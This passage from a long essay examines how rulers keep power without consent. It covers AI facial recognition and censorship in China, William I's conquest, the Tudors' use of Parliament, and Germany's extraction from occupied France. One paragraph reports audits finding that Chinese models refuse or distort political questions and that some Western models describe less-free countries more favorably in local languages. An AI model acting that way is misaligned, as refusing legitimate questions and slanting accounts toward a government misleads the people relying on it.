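In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether surveillance prevents unrest, which arrests don't show. They collected 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 between public security agencies and facial recognition companies. One, in the northeastern province of Heilongjiang, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

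When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police departments also bought more cameras. A year after buying facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

Police buy facial recognition where there is unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, because some weather makes people more likely to protest, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. They used a statistical procedure to pick the best predictors of unrest from combinations of 18 weather measures. They then tested whether weather that usually increases protest had less effect in prefectures that had already bought a lot of facial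 recognition.

The table shows how much unrest rose, in standard deviations, when the weather became one standard deviation more favorable to it.

| What the prefecture had | Rise in unrest with an average amount | Rise in unrest with one standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | 0.94 | 0.89 |
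| Unrest in the previous quarter | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Police facial recognition cut the effect of the weather on unrest by a quarter, and by more than half when combined with cameras. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest. The last two rows check whether the calmer prefectures were merely better governed or keener on new technology. If they were, purchases by hospitals and schools should have had a similar effect, but the difference there was small and could easily be due to chance.

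The result is good evidence that the technology deters some protests, though the evidence has weak points. The reduction of a quarter is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard in the simplest version of the test, but it is when the researchers allow for population. In average weather, police facial recognition made almost no difference to unrest. Purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so prefectures that bought more may have differed in some way the checks missed. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

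They also found that repression helped the industry. Within two years of a first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers. These companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Protests therefore lead to purchases that help the industry develop new products, some of which the police can use against later protests.

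*AI-tocracy* measures whether people protest. Someone who stays at home because a camera would recognize him has not changed his mind about the government, and he might protest if the camera broke.

### What frightened people leave out

Unlike facial recognition, measuring public opinion requires people to speak honestly. In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that gathering all information in one place, which had handicapped twentieth-century dictatorships, could become a decisive advantage for dictatorships once machines could process it. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in a 2022 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Farrell (2023) describes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*. They argued that officials distort any figures that affect their careers, and that a computer trained on those figures will repeat the distortions.

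They also expected errors to grow. If software wrongly rates a district as disloyal, the police patrol it more and make more arrests, which the software then uses as evidence that the rating was right. Journalists or opposition politicians might expose the mistake in a democracy, but in a dictatorship fewer people are able to, and they have reason to keep quiet. Farrell admitted that the essay offered plausible claims and did not test them.

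The political scientist Eddie Yang ran a test that drew on Kuran's idea of preference falsification. Under repression, people avoid writing anything dangerous, so software trained on their posts has few examples of the speech it is supposed to catch. In a crisis, people start writing things that were rare in those posts. Yang's paper calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", which is Wintrobe's dilemma with software in place of the informer. The paper's abstract appears in the blog post *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

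Yang started with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site similar to Twitter, and scored their political sensitivity with a model from an unnamed Chinese social media company. A later version of the work, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, reported that AI censored less accurately as repression increased, especially during political crises. According to Farrell, adding more censored posts barely improved accuracy. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly, because people there wrote things that Weibo users avoided.

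Other research supports the claim that censorship distorts the data. In *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a survey of 523 Chinese social media users, 90.4% admitted to some self-censorship and 79% had experienced censorship at least once. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained language software separately on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese-language encyclopedia, and on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The software learned very different associations from the two for concepts such as democracy and collective action.

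Yang's experiment doesn't contradict *AI-tocracy*, because recognizing a forbidden opinion is a different task from recognizing a face. The experiment measures how well a censor's software can spot dangerous speech, not whether the police can find dissidents or whether anyone is loyal. People can also control what they write much more easily than where they go, although a careful protester can make tracking harder by wearing a mask or leaving their phone at home.

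Even public posts can be useful to the police. In *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, Qin, Stromberg and Wu (2015) studied 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 and concluded that social media were an effective surveillance tool. In related work, they found that a simple method could predict, one day ahead, most of the protests and strikes they examined. In May 2013, after people in Chengdu posted calls for a Saturday demonstration against a chemical plant, the city government made that weekend working days. It could do this because people were still willing to announce a protest in public. If they stop, the police lose the warning, so a ruler has a reason to leave some speech uncensored.

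A ruler may also be able to manage without good information about opinion. A commenter on Farrell's post objected that China's one-party system had lasted since 1949 with ordinary reports from local officials. The commenter credited a cohesive elite and the party's close ties with the army, much as Hume might have.

### Language models and human censors

Yang's experiment predates the current generation of AI. He has argued that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the problem. That may be too pessimistic about censorship, since developers now train language models on text from many countries, and uncensored foreign text improved the software in his experiment. No model can recover an opinion that someone has never expressed, though it may be able to predict it from people in similar circumstances.

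Chinese platforms still combine software with human reviewers. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law 2026), a user of the messaging app WeChat describes sending a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality. The message disappeared from the user's phone and never reached the colleague. But Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, writes that people keep inventing puns and code words, so human censors still decide the ambiguous cases. He thinks it is unclear whether AI has made keeping order much cheaper.

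A government could instead ask a language model what its citizens think, but the answer might partly reflect its own propaganda. Fortune (2026) reports an audit of 6,051 prompts about 37 countries. For countries with less press freedom, models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to give more favorable descriptions in the country's main language than in English. Chinese models also avoid political questions. *Chinese AI Models Refuse or Distort Political Questions* (2026) reports that Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton put 145 politically sensitive questions to four Chinese and five Western models. The Chinese models refused to answer or gave distorted answers far more often.

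The same bias might also help a ruler by giving readers a flattering view of him that doesn't seem to come from the state. The audit measured what the models wrote, not whether anybody believed it.

### Searching a whole population

Police can use AI to find a suspect whose photograph they already have, but picking out unknown opponents from millions of people is harder. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) imagine software that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the police raise the threshold for suspicion, they accuse fewer innocent people but miss more opponents.

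Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in concluding that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. More accurate software would produce fewer false alarms, and even a list of 10,000 is much easier to investigate than a population of a million. A second check, also 99% accurate and independent of the first, would leave only about 100 innocent people on the list. But the checks might not be independent, because someone with unusual habits could look suspicious both times.

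China's pandemic controls show how such a system can cause the unrest it is meant to prevent. A colored health code on people's phones determined whether they could travel or enter public places. In 2022 depositors in Henan province planned to protest after losing access to their savings in a rural banking scandal, and local officials reportedly turned their codes red to keep them from traveling. That November, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against lockdowns, and some made political demands. Beijing relaxed the restrictions on December 7, and the authorities detained or pressured some of the protesters. Surveillance could help the police track down individuals, but it had not stopped large numbers of people with a shared grievance from protesting.

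### Whether watched people become loyal

Digital surveillance may do less damage to trust than the Stasi did, because cameras don't make people wonder which of their friends is reporting on them. Xu (2022) compared digital surveillance with surveillance by human agents, using an experiment, a national survey and the aftermath of a 2015 explosion in Tianjin. Both kinds deterred political participation. Xu concluded that digital surveillance could expand quickly without much resistance, because people find it less intrusive. That would spare a ruler some resentment without giving anyone a reason to support him.

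Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, surveyed more than 2,000 people in China online about four kinds of digital surveillance, including street cameras, and told some of them about its use for political control. People weighed the benefits against the risks, and were less willing to accept some measures when the risks were more obvious. The survey measured acceptance of surveillance, which is different from legitimacy, and respondents may have thought it unwise to criticize the police.

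Chen and Zhan argue in a separate paper, *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, that constant monitoring makes people follow everyday rules because they watch themselves and one another, but that the effect fades as people get used to the cameras and reconsider the risk of disobeying. La Boétie, by contrast, expected people to obey more readily as they got used to a master. If Chen and Zhan are right, the cameras produce compliance that depends on fear of getting caught.

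After a wave of protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke its rules on covering their hair, but women kept breaking the rules. In January 2026 millions of people demonstrated across all 31 provinces. Despite its cameras, the government still depended on men who were willing to shoot. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, it survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

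## Conquerors and usurpers in England: William I and the Tudors

Rulers who stay in power by killing people, as Iran's government did in January 2026, have sometimes founded dynasties that later generations accepted. William, Duke of Normandy, invaded England in 1066, and his army killed King Harold at the Battle of Hastings. William's descendants were still on the throne in 1485, when Henry Tudor invaded and his army killed Richard III. The Tudors then ruled until 1603.

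William I and the Tudors both took the English throne by winning a battle. William then replaced most of the people who might have objected to him. The Tudors left most such people in place and, according to one recent account, gave them a share of power in exchange for their approval.

### William's claim and coronation

William presented himself as King Edward the Confessor's heir rather than as a conqueror. Edward, his cousin, had died childless in January 1066, and William claimed that Edward had promised him the throne. BBC History Revealed's *The coronation of William of Normandy on Christmas Day in 1066* follows this version. In *The Anglo-Saxon Chronicle*, which Project Gutenberg publishes in translation, English monks wrote that Edward left the kingdom to Harold, his most powerful earl, and that the leading men chose Harold as well. Edgar Ætheling, Edward's young great-nephew, had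 the best claim by blood but no army.

After the battle, William waited at Hastings to see whether the English would submit. They didn't, and the archbishop of York and the Londoners wanted Edgar as king. So William marched on, wrecking the country as he went, until Edgar, the archbishop and the leading earls surrendered "for need, when the most harm was done", according to the *Chronicle*. William took hostages from them and promised to be a good lord, while his men went on plundering.

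Ealdred, the archbishop of York, crowned William in Westminster Abbey on Christmas Day. The History of London's *The Norman Conquest and coronation of King William at Westminster* places the ceremony directly over Edward's grave, a well-chosen spot. Ealdred asked the congregation in English whether they accepted William, a Norman bishop asked in French, and everyone shouted that they did. The Norman soldiers outside mistook the noise for a riot and set fire to nearby houses. With those soldiers outside, the shouting was no better evidence of support than the cheering at Ceauşescu's rallies.

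Ealdred would not crown William until he swore to govern as well as any earlier king, provided that the people were loyal. The oath gave the English a standard to hold William to, but its condition also gave him a reason to treat anyone who resisted him as a traitor.

William was in a hurry to be crowned. Garnett, in *Coronation and Propaganda*, points out that earlier English kings such as Æthelstan and Edward the Confessor had waited until the year after they came to power to be crowned. Harold, whose claim was also open to challenge, had taken the crown on the day of Edward's funeral.

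The Church helped William. He avoided Stigand, the archbishop of Canterbury, whose appointment Rome considered irregular, and in 1070 the pope's representatives removed Stigand and crowned William a second time. The English monk who described Hastings in the *Chronicle* thought God had given the French victory because of the nation's sins. Someone who believed this could submit to William as a punishment without believing that Edward had promised him the throne.

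### Castles and the devastation of the north

Revolts followed the coronation. William imposed heavy taxes, and his deputies built castles across the country. Exeter held out against him for 18 days. In the north, people killed the earl he had sent them, along with 900 men by the *Chronicle*'s count. In 1069 a Danish fleet of 240 ships sailed into the Humber, and Edgar and the northern lords joined it.

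William responded that winter by destroying crops, livestock and villages across the north. The medieval historian Orderic Vitalis thought as many as 100,000 people died in the famine that followed. History Today's *The Harrying of the North* doubts that figure but finds a toll in the tens of thousands believable, in a country of little more than two million people. A third of the available land in Yorkshire was still waste in 1086. Bernardi's article of the same title notes that some historians have called the campaign genocide, while others think it was in keeping with the standards of the time.

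The north did not rise on that scale against William again, which fits Zhukov's modern finding that repression stops rebels only when it is extreme. But this obedience did not mean that the English accepted Norman rule. Englishmen kept ambushing Normans in woods and remote places, according to the *Dialogue concerning the Exchequer*, a treasury handbook from the late 1170s. Torturing suspects didn't stop the killings, so the kings began to fine the whole neighborhood when someone secretly killed a Norman and escaped.

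The fine could reach £44. In 1086, only about 250 people in England had land that brought in £40 or more a year. The king would not have needed to threaten whole districts with so large a fine if his subjects had willingly reported murderers.

### A new ruling class

William at first worked with English officials. The History of English Podcast (2021) describes how he replaced them with French-speaking allies after the revolts, in both the Church and government. The results are unusually well documented because Domesday Book, the survey he ordered of almost the whole country in 1086, records who held each estate that year and who had held it in 1066.

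In *Domesday Book and the Transformation of English Landed Society 1066–1086*, Baxter and Lewis provisionally count about 1,600 English landholders in 1086, who together held about 8% of the country's landed wealth. Even these figures are generous, because they count anyone who had lived in England under Edward the Confessor as English. Around 150 people, nearly all newcomers, held nine-tenths of the land by value directly from the king, though they let some of it to their own tenants.

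Land was also concentrated in few hands before the conquest, when 47 people held 45% of it. But Edward had faced a family almost as rich as he was. His estates brought in about £8,230 a year, while Harold and his relatives had about £5,800, not counting Harold's sister, who was Edward's queen. By 1086 the king's income from land had roughly doubled, and the combined income of the very richest landholders below him had fallen by 44%.

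The new landholders had a strong reason to believe in William's claim. All of them held their estates from the king, directly or through another lord, so a Norman who denied that William was the rightful king would have cast doubt on his own title. Domesday Book supported the claim by comparing 1086 with the time of King Edward and treating Harold as an earl who had never been king.

William also broke up the old estates. Only 26 of the laymen who held land directly from him got half or more of it from a single English predecessor. Most estates combined land from dozens of earlier owners, and sometimes more than a hundred. Historians disagree about how much of this William planned, and some think his followers grabbed what they could. Baxter and Lewis think he kept firm control, partly because the men who most often witnessed his charters tended to get the most land. Either way, few of the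 local followings an English lord could once have called out to fight survived intact.

Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine official who wrote *The Prince* around 1513, thought a kingdom with powerful hereditary nobles was easy to invade, because some of them would always be discontented enough to help. He thought it was hard to keep, because the conqueror could neither satisfy all the nobles nor get rid of them, and those who remained would lead the next revolt. William had solved this problem by getting rid of almost all of them.

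Machiavelli also warned rulers not to take people's property, because men forget the death of a father sooner than the loss of an inheritance. William took thousands of inheritances and got away with it, largely because the families he robbed were dead, in exile, or working as tenants on land they had once owned. This fits another of Machiavelli's rules, that an injury should be so severe that the ruler need not fear revenge.

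Ordinary farmers also lost out. The number of free landholders with land worth a pound a year or less fell by about nine-tenths in the Domesday records. Most of them were still alive, but the surveyors no longer classed them as free landholders.

William did keep the English local courts, the sheriffs and the land tax, and he confirmed the Londoners' laws as they had stood in Edward's day. Machiavelli later advised some new rulers to keep a conquered country's laws and taxes. William gave up little by doing so, since English government raised money very efficiently. A villager with a dispute over a field could still take it to the same kind of court.

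### When the English accepted Norman kings

A monk who had lived at William's court wrote the king's obituary in the *Chronicle* in 1087, 21 years after Hastings. He described people obeying William out of fear, and wrote that William didn't care if everyone hated him, because they had to do what he wanted "if they would live, or have land". The monk thought this fear had some good results, and he praised the peace William had kept, in which a man could cross the kingdom unharmed with his bosom full of gold.

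A better test came the next year, when many of the greatest Norman lords rebelled against William's son, William Rufus, in favor of his elder brother Robert. Rufus asked the English for help and promised them the best laws the country had ever had, an end to unjust taxes, and the return of their woods and hunting rights. The English marched to Kent and helped him take the rebels' castles, though they could have stayed at home or taken advantage of their conquerors' quarrel.

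Some of them probably wanted revenge on their Norman landlords, and Rufus had offered good terms. Still, they fought for a Norman king when he could not easily have punished them for refusing. Rufus soon broke his promises. In 1094 he called up 20,000 Englishmen to fight in Normandy, took the half-pound each man had been given for the journey, and sent them home.

Rufus died in a hunting accident in August 1100, and his younger brother Henry had himself crowned three days later, before Robert could return from crusade. Henry promised to undo Rufus's injustices and keep the best laws of earlier kings. That November he married Edith, also called Maud, the daughter of the Scottish king and of Edgar Ætheling's sister. The *Chronicle* stressed that her mother belonged to the true royal family of England.

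So 34 years after Hastings, Henry, a Norman king with a doubtful claim, thought English opinion was worth courting. Despite the marriage, many leading men backed Robert the following year, and Henry had to promise Robert 3,000 marks of silver a year to settle the dispute. The marriage mattered more in the long run, because the couple's grandson, Henry II, could claim descent from both William the Conqueror and the old English kings.

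In the late 1170s, the *Dialogue* reported that the English and Normans had intermarried so much that it was hardly possible to tell them apart. Officials had therefore started to impose the murder fine after almost any secret killing. Henry II's treasurer wrote the *Dialogue*, so he had reason to describe a contented kingdom, but he had less reason to invent a change in how the treasury collected a fine. He made an exception for serfs, who could not leave their land without their lord's permission and whose views of the dynasty seem to have gone unrecorded.

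William succeeded mostly by replacing English landholders. By 1086 he could have had the sincere support of the people who held nine-tenths of the land without changing a single Englishman's mind. The English came to accept Norman rule later and more slowly, through marriage, promises and the deaths of people who remembered 1066, as Hume and La Boétie would have expected. Winning them over was also easier because few of those who remained had the land or followers to lead a revolt.

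William could have lost England in 1069. The Danes had a fleet, the northerners had an army, and Edgar had royal blood. If they had combined effectively under one leader, or if William had died that year with his sons still young, England might well have had another king. His victory was expensive even for him, since Baxter and Lewis found that the value of land in Yorkshire fell by two-thirds between 1066 and 1086.

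### Why a weak king may want a strong Parliament

Henry Tudor became Henry VII after killing Richard III at the Battle of Bosworth in 1485. His claim to the throne came through his mother and was weak. Several people had stronger claims, and he could not replace the English nobility with foreigners as William had.

Greif and Rubin developed a general theory of what rulers do in this position. Every society has what they call a legitimacy principle, a shared idea of who has the right to rule and how a ruler can show it. In medieval England the best qualification was to be the last king's eldest legitimate son, which Weber would have called traditional authority. A ruler who falls short of that standard can turn to legitimating agents such as a church or parliament. These agents must be free to refuse him and able to know whether his claim is good.

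Their approval is worth having only if the ruler gains more from it than he loses by giving them a say over policy. Suppose a king's program would be worth 100 to him if everyone complied, but his claim is weak and he gets only 30% compliance on his own. The approval of a strong, widely respected parliament would raise compliance to 90%, but he would have to make concessions that reduce his gain by 25, leaving him with 65. A weak parliament that nobody took very seriously might accept concessions worth only 5, but its approval would raise compliance only to 45%, leaving him with 40. He does best with the strong parliament, and if his is weak, he should try to strengthen it.

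Now suppose his successor has an excellent claim and gets 80% compliance on his own. The strong parliament could raise that to 95%, but concessions would leave him with only 70, so he would rather rule without it. That will be difficult, because people have learned to look for its approval and its members do not want to give up their influence. The theory therefore predicts cooperation between weak kings and parliaments, and conflict when a king with a strong claim inherits a strong parliament.

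### From the pope to Parliament

Henry VII tried to strengthen his claim by marrying Elizabeth of York, the daughter of an earlier king from the rival branch of the royal family. For years he still faced pretenders who claimed to be her missing brothers. Machiavelli advised new princes to wipe out the old ruler's family. Henry did this in part, executing the Earl of Warwick, Elizabeth's cousin and a possible rival, in 1499.

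Henry VII also turned to the pope. *Endogenous Political Legitimacy* (Greif and Rubin, 2023) describes a papal decree of 1486 that confirmed his right to the throne and threatened to excommunicate subjects who disobeyed him. Priests across England received an English translation to read to their parishioners. His son Henry VIII wrote a treatise against Martin Luther in 1521, and the pope rewarded him with the title "Defender of the Faith".

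In return, Greif and Rubin argue, the Tudors gave senior churchmen influence over policy. From 1485 to 1529, high clergy continuously held the offices of Lord Chancellor and Keeper of the Privy Seal, two of the most important in the government. After the split with Rome, they held them for only 2 of 138 office-years, excluding the reign of the Catholic Mary I. The clergy's hold on these offices before 1529 is weak evidence for a Tudor bargain, because bishops had commonly served as chancellor for centuries. The sudden drop afterward is stronger evidence, though a king fighting the Church had other reasons not to employ bishops.

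The bargain with Rome broke down over Henry VIII's marriage. By 1527 he had concluded that his wife, Catherine of Aragon, would not give him a son, and he asked the pope to annul the marriage. The pope delayed, perhaps because Catherine's nephew, the Holy Roman Emperor, objected. Between 1529 and 1536 Henry got his annulment, took control of the English Church and separated it from Rome. He now needed another source of approval for policies that Rome condemned.

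Henry VIII used Parliament at every step, including on religion, royal marriage and the succession, which it had mostly not dealt with before. New acts now stated that the king made them with the consent of the Lords and Commons "and by the authority of" Parliament. Earlier kings had consulted Parliament about their laws, but now the highest authority belonged to the king, Lords and Commons acting together, an arrangement historians call the "Crown in Parliament". In 1543, after officers in London arrested a member of Parliament over a debt, Henry had him released and declared that his royal dignity was never higher than when Parliament was sitting.

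The records of Henry's reign show how much more he used Parliament after 1529.

| Measure | 1509–28 | 1529–46 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts of Parliament per year | 7.6 | 30.5 |
| Public acts per year | 4.1 | 18.9 |
| Share of days when Parliament was sitting | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| Acts per ten days of sitting | About 4 | About 6 |

A government that is changing the national religion and seizing monasteries needs many new laws, whatever its subjects think of Parliament. Greif and Rubin reply that Henry VIII could have issued proclamations, which didn't require Parliament's consent. After 1529 he issued only 0.55 proclamations for every public act, the lowest ratio in their data, which start in 1399. This helps their case, though proclamations were not a full substitute for acts, since they could not create new crimes punishable by death.

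The Tudors also added far more seats to the House of Commons than other monarchs had, until it represented almost every part of England and Wales for the first time. This makes sense if they wanted Parliament's approval to count everywhere. The towns that gained seats chose their own members, so the extra seats did not give the Crown a reliable block of votes.

It is harder to show that Parliament was free to refuse. In 1534 it made denying Henry's new title treason, and the next year Henry executed Bishop John Fisher and his former chancellor, Thomas More, for not accepting it. When northerners rebelled in 1536, Henry tricked their leaders into believing he respected their concerns, then executed them once the revolt was over. Greif and Rubin rely here on historians such as Geoffrey Elton, who thought the king could never be sure Parliament would support him. Members probably felt able to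 resist him on taxes or property, but opposing him over the Church was much more dangerous.

Mary I had to negotiate more openly. She wanted to restore Catholicism in the 1550s, but many members of Parliament owned land that Henry had confiscated from the monasteries. Parliament gave her the religious laws she wanted, and she let the owners keep the land.

Mary's accession is some evidence that people had accepted the dynasty. When Edward VI died in July 1553, his chief minister controlled London, the treasury and the Tower, and the royal council proclaimed Lady Jane Grey queen. Mary had very few soldiers at first, but an act of 1544 had named her Edward's heir. Many people joined her, the council changed sides, and she won in less than two weeks without a battle.

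Mary's early supporters couldn't have been sure that she would be able to reward them, so many must have had another reason to take the risk. It might have been the act, her descent from Henry VIII, her religion or dislike of the minister. The episode doesn't show which of these moved them, but it does show that 68 years after Bosworth, a Tudor could raise an army on the strength of her claim.

### Whether Parliament's power came from approval or from soldiers

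Many economists and political scientists date Parliament's rise to the seventeenth century. Douglass North and Barry Weingast made the best-known case for this in 1989. A king who borrows money or promises to respect property can break his word, so lenders and landowners have reason to distrust him. Parliament defeated Charles I in the civil wars of the 1640s, and its leaders helped drive out James II in 1688. After that, kings knew Parliament could remove them, so people could believe their promises. On this view, Parliament's power came from winning wars and owed little to Tudor statutes.

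Greif and Rubin tested the two accounts by counting families new to the House of Commons. If military victory had brought new people to power, the share of new families should have risen after the wars. Instead, it peaked during and after Henry's break with Rome and fell after the civil wars and 1688. That fits their theory, though the timing has other possible explanations. For example, Henry sold a great deal of monastic land cheaply, which created newly rich families who would have wanted seats anyway.

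The Stuarts, who succeeded the Tudors in 1603, behaved much as the theory predicts for kings with strong claims. James I believed that kings ruled by divine right, and his son Charles I governed without Parliament from 1629 to 1640. Charles revived fees that had medieval precedents, notably ship money. Many people considered these fees illegitimate because no king had imposed them for centuries and people now expected Parliament to approve taxes. When in session, Parliament passed at least two public acts every 10 days under the post-Reformation Tudors, but only one every 50 days under Charles.

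Greif and Rubin also use coronation dates to measure how secure monarchs felt, reasoning that someone with a doubtful claim has more to gain from a public ceremony. The Tudors waited less than 64 days on average to be crowned, and the Stuarts 210. But Henry VIII, the only Tudor to succeed his father as an adult, waited about two months, slightly less than Henry VII had after seizing the throne. This suggests the difference between the dynasties may partly reflect custom or circumstances, such as plague.

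The theory and its rival are compatible. The Tudors gave people the habit of treating Parliament's consent as necessary, which helps explain why so many were willing to fight for Parliament. That habit did not stop Charles from ruling without Parliament for 11 years, and it took an army to defeat him. Rubin, in *How Rulers Rule*, argues that the military account does not explain why Parliament was strong enough to challenge a king. He also thinks a great deal depended on luck. If Catherine of Aragon had had a healthy son, Henry might never have broken with Rome, and the Tudors could have gone on relying on the pope.

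The Tudors' bargain harmed them less than it harmed their successors. They gave up some control over policy in return for more than a century on the throne. Charles I inherited a Parliament the Tudors had strengthened, and his opponents beheaded him in 1649.

The victors then controlled the army but had no recognized claim to rule. Oliver Cromwell, their leading general, dissolved several parliaments and governed as Lord Protector. In 1657 Parliament offered him the crown, partly because people knew what legal powers a king had, but he refused. His son Richard succeeded him in September 1658 and lost power within nine months. A general marched his troops from Scotland to London, and in 1660 a newly elected Parliament invited Charles I's son to take the throne.

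## German-occupied Western Europe: what a conqueror could extract without acceptance

When Germany conquered France in 1940, its claim to rule was no more recognized than Cromwell's had been in England. Over the next four years it still extracted payments from France, which in one year exceeded half of French national output, and it needed very few Germans to collect them.

Germany invaded France on May 10, 1940, and France signed an armistice six weeks later. The Germans governed the north and west directly. In the south, Marshal Philippe Pétain, a hero of the First World War, ran a French government from Vichy. His government kept a small army and controlled economic policy in both zones, although the Germans could veto its laws in the zone they governed. In November 1942 German troops occupied the south too, but left Pétain's government in place.

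### Liberman's argument

In *Does Conquest Pay?*, the political scientist Liberman (1996) concluded that ruthless invaders could make industrial societies work for them by repressing opposition and forcing the defeated to collaborate. He examined the German occupations of both world wars, the Franco-Belgian occupation of Germany's Ruhr region in 1923–24, the Japanese empire and the Soviet bloc. His conclusion contradicted many scholars, who had assumed that a nationalistic population in a modern country would strike, sabotage and shirk until the occupation cost more than it brought in.

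By his estimate, a conquered country was worth about half as much economically as a committed ally. If an ally would put 40% of its output into the war, for example, the conqueror could expect about 20% from an unwilling country of the same size.

Liberman thought modern economies gave an occupier more control over people. A peasant who grows his own food can avoid the government for months, but a machinist in Paris needs wages, coal and a ration card, and must get each from someone the authorities can punish.

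His conclusion applied only to ruthless occupiers. He found that popular opposition defeated invaders whose morals, allies or finances kept them from using enough force.

### What France paid

The armistice made France pay for its own occupation. Germany set the charge at 400 million francs a day, far more than the occupation cost. A French negotiator protested that with so much money the Germans could "buy the whole of France". *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) covers these payments.

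| Year | Payments to Germany (billions of francs) | Share of French output |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (from June) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (until liberation) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

After adjusting for inflation, France's total payments to Germany under the occupation were 111% of French output in 1939. Germany's reparations after the First World War came to 83% of a year's output, spread over nine years, and Germany borrowed more abroad than it repaid. The economic historian Alan Milward estimated that the occupied countries together gave Germany revenue equal to 40% of what it raised from its own taxes. France supplied 42% of that revenue, equal to about 17% of Germany's own tax revenue.

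The percentages in the table are somewhat too high because official output figures miss much of the black market. But the payments exclude whatever the Germans seized, including military equipment worth about 52 billion prewar francs.

The Germans rarely had to take goods at gunpoint after the first months. A German purchasing officer who wanted trucks, for example, could pay the French manufacturer in francs from a German account at the Banque de France, and the French government had to keep that account full. The manufacturer had no particular reason to refuse the order, but the French public paid for the trucks. A French finance official later wrote that the Germans had always paid properly, with money they had stolen from the French. The government raised 30% of the money through taxes and 36% by selling bonds, and it created the other 34%. Price controls and rationing left people with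 little to spend their wages on, so many of them bought the bonds.

The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, which summarizes a later version of the study, reports that Germany took 92% of France's oil and so much of its food that adult rations fell to 1,500 calories a day. Germany also conscripted 649,000 civilians to work in its factories. Occhino and colleagues calculate that the payments alone would have required the French to consume 16% less for twenty years.

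### How so few Germans governed France

Until 1943 Germany needed fewer than 40,000 men to administer all of France, according to The Wilson Quarterly, and many of them were unfit or too old for the front. That is roughly one German for every thousand French people, whereas the Stasi, counting its informers, had one person for every 75 East Germans. Counts that leave out the garrison are lower, at about 1,500 German administrators and 6,000 police. These figures understate the force behind the occupation, because Germany could also send in combat troops, but the Germans had to use little of that force from day to day.

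French officials did most of the work of running occupied France. The armistice, which *Occupation of France* quotes, ordered officials in the occupied territory to obey the German military authorities and "collaborate fully" with them. Tax inspectors, policemen and railway managers stayed in their jobs. A farmer who handed over his grain quota in 1941 dealt with a Frenchman he had probably known before the war.

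Many French politicians thought that collaboration was the lesser evil, since Germany would otherwise take what it wanted by force. In 1941 French leaders also expected Britain to surrender soon and wanted a good position in a Europe that Hitler would dominate, so they gave him more money and workers than the armistice required.

The Germans punished people who hadn't resisted as well as those who had. According to Chemins de mémoire, a French government history site, four resistance fighters derailed a train near Caen in April 1942, killing 28 German servicemen on leave, and the Germans executed 24 prisoners in response. Two weeks later saboteurs attacked the same stretch of track and killed ten more soldiers. The Germans then executed another 28 prisoners, arrested 120 local people and deported 80 of them to Auschwitz.

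Anyone who considered loosening a rail had to weigh strangers' lives as well as his own, and he knew that one derailment would not drive the Germans out. Forty thousand men could not have run France if most French officials and workers had stopped cooperating on the same day, as La Boétie would have urged, but the first people to refuse would have faced the firing squad alone.

### How much the Germans relied on French authority

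Germany lacked legitimacy in France but used people who had it. Pétain had commanded French forces at Verdun in 1916, and the army had rotated about half its line regiments through his command there, regardless of their politics. The home towns of those regiments later produced 7% more Nazi collaborators than other towns. Some of the obedience Germany received was evidently obedience to Pétain.

A comparison with Eastern Europe also suggests that local authority was valuable. Liberman found that Western Europeans contributed far more per person to the German war economy than Poles, Ukrainians or Greeks did. In Poland and Ukraine, the Germans did not work through a national government like Pétain's. But Western Europe was also richer, and the Nazis intended to destroy much of the Slavic population, so Slavs had little to gain by cooperating.

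When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923, the German government told officials, miners and railwaymen not to cooperate, and paid them while they stayed away from work. The occupiers got little coal until Berlin abandoned the policy that September. But they were much less brutal than the Nazis, so the episode doesn't show whether a similar refusal would have worked in 1940.

Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, compared neighboring communes, the smallest French municipalities, on either side of the line between the German and Vichy zones. The line cut through existing districts. If its exact course was arbitrary, communes close to it should have been alike except in who governed them. They found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side. Violence was worse where the political groups Vichy excluded were strong, which led them to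 think that Vichy had co-opted the groups to which it gave power.

In *Lines of Demarcation*, Kocher and Monteiro (2016) objected that the Germans had not drawn the line arbitrarily. *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*, a later summary of their project, explains that the Germans placed it to keep strategic railways on their own side. Within ten kilometers of the line, communes in the German zone had on average more than twice as much double-track railway as those in the Vichy zone, and the railways attracted saboteurs.

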